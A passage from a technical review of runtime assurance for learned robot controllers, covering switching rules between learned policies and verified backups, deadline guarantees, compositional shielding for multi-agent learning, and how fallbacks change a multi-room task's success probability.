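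Part of the performance loss may come from an unlucky time limit. In one of the published runs, the backup takes over after 10 seconds, a quarter of a second before the network would normally have finished. The tree also uses the backup close to the goal, because the network is bad at small corrections. Sprague and Ögren don't separate the two effects.

Their simulation also departs from their proof. The backup's stability proof allows the cart to move more than 31 pole lengths from the centre, so in the safety proof the emergency controller waits until the cart has gone that far. It also needs room to stop the cart, so any obstacle must be more than 93 pole lengths from the centre. In the simulation, the emergency controller takes over at 4 pole lengths. This allows a more reasonable length of track, but the proof no longer rules out an endless cycle in which the backup moves the cart past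 4 pole lengths and the emergency controller brings it back.

### Giving the learned policy more time

A fixed time limit has to allow for the worst place the learned policy might leave the robot. If the backup needs 40 seconds from a far alcove and at most 25 from everywhere else, allowing for the alcove gives the learned policy 15 seconds less in every run, even when the robot never goes near it.

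van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering for Liveness*, combine the clock with a filter that keeps the robot out of such places. They consider machines that may leave a set of states but must return within T seconds each time. The filter changes the main controller's commands as little as possible while making sure that the backup could still bring the machine back in T_b seconds. The clock starts when the machine leaves the set. If the machine hasn't returned after T − T_b seconds, the backup takes over and brings it back within the T_b seconds that remain.

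They demonstrated this on a simulated racing drone that has to see a beacon at least every 6 seconds to keep track of its position. The backups need 2.2 seconds to bring a beacon into view, so the main controller can fly without one for up to 3.8 seconds. During the race, a backup took over twice, climbing to see one beacon and descending to see another, and the drone still flew through both gates.

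In the second room, a filter that kept the robot out of the alcove would raise the learned policy's time limit from 20 seconds to 35. But the filter must simulate the backup at every step, and there must always be a command that keeps the return possible. The proof by van Wijk and colleagues also assumes that the machine follows its equations exactly.

### Treating a deadline as a safety condition

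In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2023) make the time left before a deadline part of the recoverable set. They consider requirements that whenever one thing happens, another must follow within a fixed time. In one example, two water tanks are connected. Water constantly drains from the right tank, and a controller can add water to the left one. Neither level may exceed 0.8 metres. Whenever the right tank's level falls to 0.12 metres, it must be back up to 0.3 metres within 30 time units.

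A clock added to the model of the tanks starts when the level falls to 0.12 metres and stops when it reaches 0.3. If the clock passes 30 before then, the model enters a "bad" state that it can never leave. Meeting the deadline now means never entering the bad state, which is a safety condition, so the usual methods for computing reachable sets apply. The state consists of the two water levels and the clock, so a level of 0.1 metres might be recoverable when the clock is at 2 but not when it is at 29.

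Before the system runs, a program computes every state that the backup can reach from a small range of starting levels. If it finds a set that the backup never leaves and that contains no bad state, the backup meets the requirements for unlimited time from anywhere in that set. This is the initial recoverable set. The switching module then does the following in every control cycle:

1. It predicts the water levels and the clock at the end of the cycle if the learned policy's command goes ahead.
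2. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the command goes ahead.
3. If not, the module tries to prove on the spot that the backup could meet the requirements from there. If the proof succeeds, the module adds the new states to the recoverable set and lets the command go ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup acts for this cycle.

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the switching rule for 500 cycles with each of three deliberately crude controllers in place of the learned policy. One never added water, a clear case of stalling. Under the switching rule, that controller can stay idle as long as the backup has time to refill the tank. It may get control back in the next cycle, so the two controllers can alternate, but each of the idle controller's turns must leave the backup enough time.

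The larger example is a simulated racing car that must stay on the track and leave the kerb within 2 time units of touching it. The backup steers the car to the middle of the track and stops it. This satisfies both requirements, but the car will never complete the lap under the backup alone. A deadline guarantees only the event it applies to, so guaranteeing that the car completes the lap would require a separate deadline and a backup that keeps driving.

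Computing the car's initial recoverable set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Checking whether to switch takes about 10 milliseconds, and running a proof while the car is driving takes less than a second. If the proof is too slow, the backup can drive while it runs in the background. The first lap needs many proofs, but later laps need only about 40 each.

Engineers can choose how large a region each proof covers. With the smallest regions tested, the module extended the recoverable set 2,945 times and used the backup 123 times. With regions four times as wide, it extended the set 803 times and used the backup 268 times, because a larger region is more likely to contain a state from which the proof fails. These figures come from a simplified car that changes speed instantly and can point in only a limited number of directions.

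### Letting the critic judge progress

A time limit doesn't distinguish a policy that is one second from the door from one that has been circling since the start. Telling them apart requires a measure of progress. Many reinforcement-learning methods already produce one in the form of a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the learned policy will collect from the current state onwards. If the reward favours reaching the goal, the estimate should rise as the robot gets closer.

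Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use the critic to choose between the learned policy and a backup. Their method is called CALF-Wrapper, short for "critic as Lyapunov function". It stores a record, which begins as the critic's estimate for the starting state, and applies these rules at every step:

- If the robot is in the goal set, the backup acts.
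- If the critic's estimate beats the record by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new record.
- Otherwise, the learned policy still acts with a certain probability, which fades over time. The record doesn't change.
- In all remaining cases, the backup acts.

The rule handles circling by comparing each estimate with the highest so far. Each lap takes the robot past the same places, where the critic gives the same estimates, so only the first lap can set new records. If the rule instead compared each estimate with the previous one, the learned policy could regain control on every lap, whenever the estimate rose.

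The random allowance is included because the critic's estimates are sometimes wrong. It lets a good policy continue through a temporary fall in the estimate, which may need to happen when the policy goes round an obstacle, for instance. At step t, the allowance applies with probability p × λᵗ, where p is at most 1 and λ is less than 1.

### Why the backup eventually takes over for good

Every time the learned policy gets control by beating the record, the record rises by at least ν. If the critic's estimate starts at v₀ and can never exceed v_max, this can happen at most (v_max − v₀)/ν times. For example, with a starting estimate of −30, a maximum of 0 and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 60 times. A neural network's output has no natural maximum, so Malaniya and colleagues cap the critic's output at the highest total reward the task allows, which is 0 for a task that only gives penalties.

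The random allowance also runs out, because it gives the learned policy an expected total of at most p/(1 − λ) steps, which is 20 for p = 1 and λ = 0.95. With probability 1, the learned policy therefore gets control in this way only finitely many times, and after its last action only the backup acts. If the backup reaches the goal from every state with at least a certain probability, the combination reaches it with at least that probability.

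This proof uses only the critic's maximum, so the guarantee holds even if the critic is wrong everywhere. Malaniya and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the critic's estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 200 times the threshold. The simulated machine still reached the goal in all 100 trials on each of four tasks, at every noise level. At the highest noise level, total reward fell clearly on two tasks, from −560 to −658 on one and from 23 to −22 on the other.

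The proof requires the backup to work from every state in which the learned policy might leave the machine, but CALF-Wrapper never checks whether the current state is recoverable.

The guarantee also covers only the long run, whereas a subtask contract has a deadline. In the pendulum swing-up task, one of the four, a new record must raise the critic's estimate by at least the threshold of 0.0155, and the estimate cannot exceed 0. If it starts at −300, the learned policy could set about 19,350 records before reaching that maximum, but a trial lasts only 200 steps.

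Malaniya and colleagues also prove a bound on how soon the machine is likely to reach the goal if the backup approaches it at a known rate. Suppose the backup needs ℓ uninterrupted steps. If the learned policy acts at most m times, its actions divide the run into at most m + 1 stretches of backup control, so a run of (m + 1) × ℓ steps must contain at least ℓ backup steps in a row. With ℓ = 50 and m = 3, a run of 200 steps is long enough. With m = 19,350, the run length needed for this guarantee rises to nearly a million steps. A designer with a real deadline should therefore add a timer that disables the learned policy while the backup still has enough time to reach the goal.

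### Results with weak and strong policies

Malaniya and colleagues tested three saved versions of each learned policy, which they chose for their low, middling and high total reward (the return). They also compared six settings of the random allowance. "Conservative" has no allowance. In the other settings, the allowance alone gives the learned policy an expected share of the steps that ranges from 10 per cent in "Guarded" through 50 per cent in "Balanced" to 95 per cent in "Almost Open". The table gives the average return on the pendulum task and the share of 100 trials that ended in the goal. Returns closer to zero are better:

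| Controller | Low-return policy | Mid-return policy | High-return policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | −1,096 (0%) | −703 (0%) | −341 (77%) |
| Backup alone | −373 (100%) | −373 (100%) | −373 (100%) |
| Conservative | −372 (100%) | −254 (100%) | −215 (100%) |
| Guarded | −376 (100%) | −258 (100%) | −203 (100%) |
| Balanced | −675 (72%) | −482 (94%) | −220 (100%) |
| Almost Open | −1,051 (2%) | −674 (3%) | −306 (84%) |

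With the high-return policy, Guarded did much better than either controller alone. The learned policy was quick when it succeeded but failed in 23 per cent of trials, while the backup always succeeded but was slow. Results were similar on a harder version of the cart and pole, where Guarded reached the goal in every trial. Its average return was −481, compared with −625 for the learned policy alone, which reached the goal in 92 per cent of trials, and −763 for the backup alone. Across all four tasks and six settings, the combination had a significantly better return than the backup in 23 of 24 comparisons.

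Guarded and Conservative reached the goal in all 100 trials with every version of every policy. That is not enough to establish a contract of 0.984 from a single starting state, which requires 186 successes in a row.

#### Weak policies

With the low-return policies, the combination was significantly better than the backup in only one of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 15. The worst losses came in a task where an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. The backup alone averaged a return of −660. Guarded averaged −1,889, and Conservative averaged −1,148 although it gave the learned policy only 11 per cent of the steps.

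A weakness in the rule would help to explain this. A new record means that the machine is in a better state than before, but not that the learned policy's next action will be good. The backup may have produced all of the improvement, and the better it does, the more often the rule gives the learned policy control. CALF-Wrapper therefore protects the machine's ability to reach the goal when the policy is bad, but it doesn't protect the return.

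#### Permissive settings

Almost Open satisfies the same long-run guarantee as Guarded, but with the mid-return policy it got the pendulum to its goal in only 3 per cent of trials. The backup would eventually take over for good, but the trials last only 200 steps. The learned policy's random chance of acting falls by about 0.05 per cent per step and is still 90 per cent at the end of a trial, whereas in Guarded it falls by 5 per cent per step and is negligible long before then.

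A high return can hide this kind of failure. In another task, a robot has to reach a goal and can earn a bonus by intercepting a moving treasure on the way. With the high-return policy, a setting that reserved 70 per cent of the steps for the learned policy had an average return of 34.0, slightly above Guarded's 33.3. But that setting finished in the goal, as the contract requires, in only 6 per cent of trials, while Guarded did so every time.

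An alternative to switching is to train the policy to keep its failure rate within a limit. Malaniya and colleagues did this for all four tasks, and the best versions reached the goal in 99 or 100 per cent of trials. Early versions reached it in 0, 97, 1 and 79 per cent, depending on the task. Guarded had a higher average return than the best constrained policy on every task, but the constrained policies don't need a backup during operation.

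#### No protection from danger

Malaniya and colleagues state that CALF-Wrapper can't detect or prevent violations of safety conditions, and that their results don't establish that a machine avoids collisions. In the second room, the critic's estimate could set a new record one step from the lava, and the rule would then give control to the learned policy. A separate safety module would have to be able to overrule both controllers. Overruling the backup brings back the problem of blocking, because the proof assumes that the backup eventually runs without interruption.

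### Repaying lost progress before control returns

CALF-Wrapper reaches the goal by gradually excluding the learned policy. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) instead lets the learned policy return after each takeover, but only once the backup has made up for the progress the learned policy lost.

Shahna and colleagues measure the remaining work with a function that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The learned policy keeps control as long as this measure falls by a minimum amount at every step. But the module can test this only after the robot has moved, so the last step before a takeover may already have increased the remaining work, which they call a debt. The backup can return control only after it has reduced the remaining work by more than the largest possible debt.

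Suppose the largest possible debt is 3 units and the backup must reduce the remaining work by 5 units before returning control. If it takes over with 40 units remaining, it keeps control until at most 35 remain. The learned policy can then reduce the work further, and its last step before the next takeover can add at most 3 units, so that takeover happens with at most 38 remaining. Each takeover therefore starts at least 2 units lower than the one before. If the remaining work can never exceed 100 units, there can be at most 51 takeovers, and after the last one, whichever controller is in charge reaches the goal. If the backup reduced the work by only 2 units each time, the remaining work could go from 40 to 38 to 41, and the robot could never finish even though the backup always made progress.

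Shahna and colleagues prove that the robot switches a finite number of times and reaches the goal in a finite number of steps. The proof requires exact measurements of the state, a bound on the debt that holds for every possible disturbance, and a backup that works from every state in which it might take over. This is much more than a cap on a critic. A minimum time between switches would not be enough, because time spent under the backup doesn't guarantee any particular amount of progress.

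In 20 simulated runs, the robot reached the goal every time with the repayment rule and 18 times without it. The two failed runs ended because the software found no permitted way to continue; the robot had not crashed or got stuck. The learned policy and the backup each reached the goal in all 20 runs when used alone, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the rule helps when a policy really stalls. Without the rule, 742 of 796 returns of control happened before the backup had repaid enough, so early returns are at least common in this simulation.

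Shahna and colleagues also tested the system on a 6,000-kilogram robot in 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground. The backup took control eight times, and each time it made up the shortfall in progress and returned control to the learned policy. They haven't verified that this robot meets the conditions of their proof. To do so, they would need to bound how far the real machine can depart from its model and allow for errors in its estimated position.

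## Subtasks that must switch together

The switching rules described so far protect one controller at a time, but many robots run several at once. For example, a planner chooses where to go, a navigation controller steers there, and a motor controller turns the wheels. Engineers can give each component its own backup and switching module, but one component's backup may work only if another component has switched to its backup too.

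Suppose a rover's battery is running low. The planner's switching module detects this in time, and the planner's backup sends the rover to the last charging station, with enough charge to return the way it came. But the navigation controller has no energy limit and treats the station like any other destination. It takes a shortcut that turns out to be blocked, and the rover drains its battery on the detour. Navigation's own switching module checks only for collisions, so it detects no problem, and the rover is stranded even though both switching modules worked as designed.

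In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues solve this problem with coordinated switching. When one component switches to its backup, it forces another to switch too. They demonstrate this on a simulated two-wheeled rover called Quickbot.

### The rover and its two backups

The rover must visit a list of targets without hitting anything or running out of power. It has no map of the obstacles or charging stations, and detects a station only when it passes within 0.1 metres. It starts at a station and has three components:

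| Component | Runs every | Normal controller | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | 0.2 s | Chooses the next target | Sends the rover to the last station it passed |
| Navigation | 0.1 s | Drives to the target and stops for obstacles | Retraces the rover's recorded path |
| Motor control and the rover itself | 0.05 s | Turns the wheels as requested | None |

Without a map, the path the rover has already travelled is the only one known to be clear and to need a predictable amount of energy. Phan and colleagues considered three ways to retrace it. Replaying the motor commands in reverse is exact in theory, but small errors accumulate. Turning towards each recorded point and driving straight to it corrects the errors, but uses more energy and cuts corners, so the rover might hit something. They chose the third way, which is to calculate, for each step, the speed and turning rate that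 bring the rover closest to the next recorded point. This keeps the errors bounded and the path close to the original.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract lists a component's inputs and outputs, an assumption about the rest of the system, and a guarantee that the component must provide whenever the assumption holds. (Klukas and Neary use contracts of this family for teams of learning agents.) The rover's contracts are:

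- **Mission planning** assumes that, whenever its backup is in control, returning to the station takes at most 1 + ε times the energy used since leaving it. The small constant ε allows for errors in retracing the path. The component guarantees that the battery always holds enough charge to return.
- **Navigation** assumes that the rover has certain physical properties, such as a maximum speed. It guarantees that the rover never hits an obstacle and that, whenever the planner's backup is in control, the return stays within the energy budget.
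- **Motor control and the rover** assume nothing and guarantee those physical properties.

Navigation's guarantee limits its energy use only after the planner switches from its normal controller to its backup. Because only navigation's own backup is certain to stay within that limit, navigation has to switch to it in the same step as the planner.

Phan and colleagues connect the planner's decision directly to navigation's switching module. Navigation runs immediately after the planner, so the two switch together, provided the computations take negligible time.

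### The proof rule

The notation ⟨p⟩ M ⟨q⟩ means that if p holds at the start of an update period, component M guarantees q until the end of it. M₁ ∥ M₂ means that both components run together, and "true" stands for an assumption that always holds. The proof rule is:

> If ⟨p⟩ M₁ ⟨q⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨p⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨q⟩

If M₁ provides q whenever p holds, and M₂ provides p unconditionally, then together they provide q unconditionally. M₁ may depend on M₂, but not the reverse.

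Phan and colleagues apply the rule twice. Navigation depends on the rover's physical properties, which the rover provides unconditionally, so navigation and the rover together guarantee the energy budget. The planner depends on that budget, so all three components guarantee that the rover can always return to a station. Induction over the update periods extends this guarantee to the whole run.

They also prove that the rover never hits an obstacle, assuming that obstacles never move. Navigation's normal controller already contains a Simplex module for avoiding collisions, and navigation's backup controller retraces a path that was clear the first time.

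### Deriving the battery threshold

The same contracts determine when the planner must switch. Let B be the remaining charge and F the energy used since the last station. If the planner's normal controller keeps control for one more period, the rover may afterwards have to return from wherever it ends up. In the worst case, this takes:

- E to drive for that period at maximum power
- T to turn round
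- R to get back to its present position
- (1 + ε)F to retrace the rest of the path

The planner therefore needs this rule:

> Switch to the backup if B ≤ E + T + R + (1 + ε)F

In the simulation, a full battery holds 100 units, E and R are each 2.032, T is 1.524 and ε is zero. The planner switches when B is at most F + 5.588. A rover that leaves with a full battery and passes no other station has to turn back after using about 47 units. If retracing could use 10 per cent more charge than the outward journey, the rover would have to turn back after using about 45.

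The calculation depends on navigation only through the energy guarantee. A team could rewrite the path-retracing software without changing the threshold, as long as the same ε applied.

In the published run, the rover reached its first target and was on the way to the second when it turned back with 29.07 units left. It reached the station with 0.07 units. Under the rule, it could arrive with so little only if the last period before the switch used nearly the full 2.032 units. If navigation had switched one step later than the planner, the rover could have run out of power just short of the station. After recharging, the rover took a different route and reached the second target.

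The evidence for safety is the proof, since the one simulated journey mainly illustrates the method. The proof assumes that the rover can stop and change speed instantly, and that the return uses as much energy as the outward journey because the wheels turn at the same speeds. The energy assumption is reasonable on a level floor, but a rover that had driven down a ramp would need a much larger ε.

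### Visiting every target in time

The energy guarantee keeps the rover from being stranded but doesn't ensure that it visits its targets. If a target were more than 47 units of energy from the nearest station, the rover would keep turning back. So Phan and colleagues design a second version with a deadline for visiting all the targets. This time the rover has a map of the obstacles, and they assume that its battery lasts for the whole mission.

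The planner's normal controller may add intermediate points to improve the route, while its backup gives navigation the remaining targets in order. Navigation's backup finds a clear path on the map and follows it only by turning on the spot and driving straight at a constant speed. This makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on the time for each leg.

At every update, the planner's switching module considers all the places where the rover could be one period later. It adds up the time bounds for the remaining legs from the worst of those places. The normal controllers may continue only if:

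> longest time the backups could need < time remaining − one planner period

The published version calls this the switching condition, but it must be the condition for not switching. Suppose the remaining legs could take 40, 30 and 20 seconds from the worst reachable place. With a planner period of 0.2 seconds, the planner and navigation must both switch unless more than 90.2 seconds remain. If only the planner switched, navigation would receive the right targets, but nothing would limit how long its normal controller took to reach them.

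Phan and colleagues outline a proof that the rover finishes on time, but they don't simulate this version or combine the two guarantees. A rover that had to both recharge and meet a deadline would need time bounds that included the trips back to a station, and its planner would need a rule for choosing between two backups that send it to different places.

### The alternative of checking every combination

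Engineers could do without contracts by giving one central module control over all the switches. If each of n components can run either its normal controller or its backup, there are 2ⁿ combinations. For each combination, engineers would calculate the states from which the whole system stays safe indefinitely. At every check, the central module would keep the current combination only if it was certain to keep the system safe until the next check and leave it recoverable. Otherwise, the module would switch to a combination that met both conditions.

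Two components have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Each calculation must also cover every component's state variables at once, which is impractical with a grid for more than a few variables. With contracts, engineers analyse each component separately, using only the others' guarantees.

Contracts can be more restrictive than a central module, though. If the rover is already facing a station one metre away, its normal navigation controller might be adequate, and a central module could leave it in control, but the contract still requires navigation to switch. Somebody also has to write suitable contracts, and Phan and colleagues left a general method for finding them to future work.

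### Why SOTER's modules can switch separately

Desai and colleagues prove that a set of well-formed SOTER modules keeps all its safety conditions together, provided that the modules share no controllers and no two publish to the same output. The modules for the route planner, flight controller and battery on their surveillance drone therefore switch independently.

The proof works because engineers must first show that each module is safe in a completely nondeterministic context, where everything outside the module may behave in any way. Adding the other modules only removes some of those behaviors, so each safety proof still holds. The rule about outputs prevents two modules from overwriting each other's commands.

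The rover's planner can't meet this requirement. If navigation may do anything, it could drive the rover in circles until the battery is empty, so no battery threshold is high enough. SOTER's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the rover.

The drone's battery module seems to have the same problem. Its backup plans a landing, but another module has to fly it. The charge reserved for landing is enough only if that module uses no more than expected. Desai and colleagues point out that their results also hold when the context is more restricted, but they don't write this restriction into a contract.

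They acknowledge that a switch in one module may require a switch in another, but they left coordinated switching to future work because it complicates the architecture. They preferred each component to secure its own guarantees, since this makes complex systems easier to build.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to split a safety requirement between robots that still switch controllers independently. If two approaching robots must together reduce their closing speed by 2 metres per second each second, each robot's backup controller provides half of that reduction. While a robot is using its normal controller, it checks that it and its neighbours would still be recoverable after the next step, even if they all issued the worst possible commands.

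The equal split rules out some safe behaviour, such as one robot braking by the full amount while the other carries on. In a simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock, the normal controllers alone repeatedly let robots come too close to each other. With the added modules, the robots kept their distance, and the backups were in control only 2.47 per cent of the time. But equal shares work only if each robot can do its half, and the rover's planner can't save energy in place of navigation.

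### Guarantees between learning agents

The same dependence arises when several agents learn to work together. Researchers often protect them with shields, which block unsafe actions and let the learned policy choose among the rest. Shields therefore need no backup controller, but they must account for what the other agents might do.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives the example of a line of cars. Each car must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car in front. A car in the middle can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it can no longer control its own gap. No shield can therefore guarantee that car's safety by itself.

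In their solution, each car's shield assumes that the car behind won't hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. The rover's proof rule then applies repeatedly up the line, with each shield's guarantee justifying the next shield's assumption.

Using separate shields also takes much less computation. For three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues needed 78 minutes to compute one central shield, even after reducing the maximum gap to 50 metres. Separate shields for the same problem took 3 seconds. With the full maximum gap of 200 metres, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

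### Making circular guarantees sound

Some guarantees can't be put in order because they depend on each other. Suppose two cars drive very close together. The rear car can avoid a crash only if the front car never brakes sharply, and the front car can guarantee not to stop suddenly only if the rear car never hits it. Each guarantee holds if the other does, but both can also fail together without either car violating its conditional guarantee.

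Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make such circular guarantees sound by checking them all at once. They call the set of guarantees, one for each agent, a contract. Before the agents start learning, a program does the following for each candidate contract:

1. It checks that the guarantees together imply the safety condition for the whole team.
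2. It turns each guarantee into a small monitor that enters a "bad" state once the agent has irreversibly broken it.
3. It lists every combination of a state of the environment and states of the monitors.
4. It deletes a combination if a monitor is in a bad state. It also deletes one if there is no way to give every agent a list of allowed actions such that all possible choices from the lists lead to combinations that remain.
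5. It repeats the deletions until nothing changes. The result is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of combinations that survives this test.

If the starting combination survives, the program certifies the contract and gives each agent its lists of allowed actions. The agents start inside the surviving set, and any choices they make from their lists keep them inside it, so by induction no agent ever breaks its guarantee. For the two cars, the program would need to find limits on braking and following distance that work in every combination, so that neither guarantee is merely assumed.

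The agents don't need to communicate while they act, as long as each can work out its current list from its own observations. The safety proof also requires an accurate finite model of everything that could happen.

#### What the guarantees make possible

Two robots meet at a narrow doorway. Each can wait or go, and the only unsafe outcome is that both go. The team earns the highest reward if the first robot goes and the second waits. Both robots wait if each one's shield has to keep it safe whatever the other does. If the second robot guarantees to wait, the first robot's shield can let it go.

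In one of the six simulated tasks that Adalat and colleagues used, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, goes through. The runner must always have a way back until an agent reaches the goal. Without guarantees from the other two, the runner's shield has to account for them stepping off their plates at any moment, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. When the other two guarantee to stay on their plates until an agent reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

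The table shows how many contracts the program tried and certified for each task:

| Task | Safety condition | Do independent shields work? | Tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | Keep a safe gap | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Trains on a single track | Avoid deadlock | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Collecting food together | Avoid failed attempts to load | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Routing paths on a grid | Keep reserved routes clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
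| Warehouse robots | Give way in the queue | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Doors and plates | Keep a way back for the runner | Only by keeping the runner out | 2 | 1 |

During training, another program tries the certified contracts and favours those that lead to higher team rewards. Safety doesn't depend on how well the agents learn. On the tasks where independent shields work, Adalat and colleagues report that contracts improved rewards and brought them closer to those of a shielded central controller. They trained each method only three times per task, so small differences in reward mean little.

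The tasks were also small, with two or three learning agents. The line of cars had three cars, with speeds up to 2 and gaps up to 20, while the earlier study had ten cars and gaps up to 200 metres. Circular guarantees take a lot of computation because the program has to examine the whole team's state for every candidate contract. Contracts that can be put in order avoid this. Training with contracts took about as long as training with ordinary shields, excluding the time to find and certify the contracts.

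#### Changing contracts during a run

Adalat and colleagues prove that the agents remain safe when they switch from one certified contract to another between training episodes. Their proof doesn't cover switches in the middle of a run, when a fallback usually has to happen. If the runner kept relying on the open doors while the other agents switched to a contract that let them leave their plates, the team would have the same problem as a rover whose planner switches but whose navigation doesn't.

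The same induction suggests that, for a change during a run to be safe, all the agents would have to change at the same step, and the current state, including the monitors for the new contract, would have to be in the new contract's surviving set. Changing at the same step requires the kind of shared signal that Phan and colleagues built into their rover. The guarantees would also have to hold without exception. An agent that stays on its plate with probability 0.99 fails the certification, and Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic guarantees to future work.

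## The success probability and deadline of the whole task after a fallback

Probabilistic guarantees are easier to combine when subtasks run one after another than when several agents act at once. For the robot that crosses three rooms, the contract probabilities multiply to 0.953. A fallback in one room changes that room's probability, and it also changes the route if the backup ends somewhere other than the next doorway.

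### From subtask contracts to a task-level guarantee

Neary and colleagues prove the general result using a high-level model, which is a simplified map of the task. The model treats all states from which the same subtasks can start as one place, so a whole doorway becomes a single point. At each place, a plan selects the next subtask. The robot then moves to the subtask's exit with probability p, the number in the contract, and otherwise enters a failure state that it never leaves. The theorem is:

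If every subtask meets its contract, the real robot is at least as likely to complete the task as the model predicts for the same plan.

The proof works by induction along each route, multiplying by p at each doorway. This is valid even if the robot arrives at some positions far more often than at others, because the contract covers all of them. If the plan allows several routes to the goal, the proof adds their probabilities.

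The model does not track elapsed time, but every subtask stops at its time horizon. If each of the three rooms has a limit of 60 seconds, a successful crossing takes at most 180 seconds.

The theorem also covers a room with a fallback, although a fallback fits the 2023 version of the framework better than the first. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), a policy chooses its action from the current state alone, but under a switching module the next action also depends on which controller is active. The 2023 version lets a policy use everything the robot has observed and done since the subtask began, so the learned policy, the switching module and the backup can count as one policy with one contract. The monitor must restart in each room, because if it carries over a suspicion score from the first room, success in the second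 no longer depends only on where the robot enters.

### The labyrinth experiment

Neary and colleagues tested the model on a simulated labyrinth with 12 subtasks and a required success probability of 0.95. Each action had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a different one. The shortest route passed through rooms with lava and used four policies. The optimiser required 0.97 from the policy for the upper lava room, but that policy reached only 0.88 after its full budget of 500,000 training steps. A route can't be more reliable than its weakest policy, so training the other three further could not have brought this route to 0.95. The optimiser switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and required about 0.99 from each of five policies. Once those were trained, the predicted success probability of the whole task rose above 0.95.

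In a second version, the robot had only camera images. The lava policy reached a success probability of 0.94, and the model predicted 0.91 for the route. That was four percentage points short, so the optimiser chose the detour again. It did the same in a third version, where the robot was a ball rolling in a physics simulator.

In the first version, the predictions closely matched the team's measured success rates for the whole task. This is good evidence that the multiplication works, but not that the contracts hold from the worst entry state. The team estimated each policy's success from 300 runs with random starting points and calls such estimates rough. If a policy succeeds in 297 of 300 runs, the estimate is 0.99, but engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the true probability is at least about 0.974. Five policies that each succeed with probability 0.974 would complete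 the detour with probability 0.88.

The 2026 successor has the same limitation. In Klukas and Neary's maze, the chess king's estimated success was 0.01 on one subtask and 0.55 on another, so the algorithm moved the whole team to a different route. Each estimate came from 128 runs. They suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, for measuring the uncertainty. With 128 runs and 95 per cent confidence, it allows an error of about 0.11, so even a perfect score supports only 0.89. (An exact calculation for a perfect score gives 0.977.)

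In both experiments, the route changed during training, but a runtime fallback has to handle a policy that gets worse after the robot is deployed.

### What a fallback restores

Suppose somebody polishes the floor of the second room, and the learned policy's success there drops from 0.984 to 0.80. The whole task now succeeds with probability 0.984 × 0.80 × 0.984, or about 0.775. A simple formula shows how much of the loss a fallback can recover. It is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it uses four quantities:

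- s is the probability that the learned policy would succeed if nobody interrupted it.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of those successful runs that the module interrupts.
- d is the share of failing runs that the module catches in time for the backup to act.
- q is the probability that the backup finishes the subtask after a switch.

The room's new success probability is:

> p′ = s(1 − f) + [s f + (1 − s) d] q

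In 1,000 runs with s = 0.80, f = 0.05, d = 0.95 and q = 0.99, the learned policy would succeed in 800. The module interrupts 40 of these and lets the other 760 finish. It also catches 190 of the 200 runs that would fail. The backup therefore takes over in 230 runs and completes about 228 of them, for a total of about 988 successes. With p′ at 0.988, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.956, and the robot meets its target again.

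The result depends heavily on d:

| Share of failures caught in time, d | Second room, p′ | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| 0.85 | 0.968 | 0.937 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.947 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 0.956 |

Dividing the target by the other two rooms' probabilities gives the success probability that the second room needs, 0.95 / 0.984², or 0.9811. Uninterrupted successes contribute 0.76, and the backup's successes after false alarms contribute 0.0396. The remaining 0.1815 must come from failures that the module catches, which contribute 0.20 × 0.99 × d, so d must be at least about 0.917. Few of the detectors described earlier catch that many failures at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

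The formula makes several assumptions:

- The module switches at most once in each run, and the learned policy doesn't regain control.
- The backup ends in the room's normal exit set before the room's deadline.
- The backup is equally likely to succeed after a false alarm and after a real one.
- All four numbers describe the room as it is now. Values of f and d measured before the polishing may be wrong afterwards, just like the old value of s.

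False alarms reduce p′ by s f (1 − q), which is only 0.0004 here because the backup is so good. If the backup can only brake, q is zero, p′ falls to 0.76, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.736, which is worse than having no fallback. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point with lift doors. The doors must almost never miss a person standing in the way, but false alarms are tolerable because people can nearly always take the stairs.

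A fallback raises the room's success probability if it repairs more failures than it ruins successes, that is, if (1 − s) d q exceeds s f (1 − q). With the same detector, a backup that works half the time would raise the success probability of the degraded policy from 0.80 to 0.875 but lower that of the original policy from 0.984 to 0.967. Installing such a backup as a precaution would therefore reduce the room's success probability for as long as the floor stays unpolished.

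### The backup gets the difficult runs

Testing the backup from the doorway gives the wrong value of q, because the backup takes over partway through a run, often one in which another controller has already failed.

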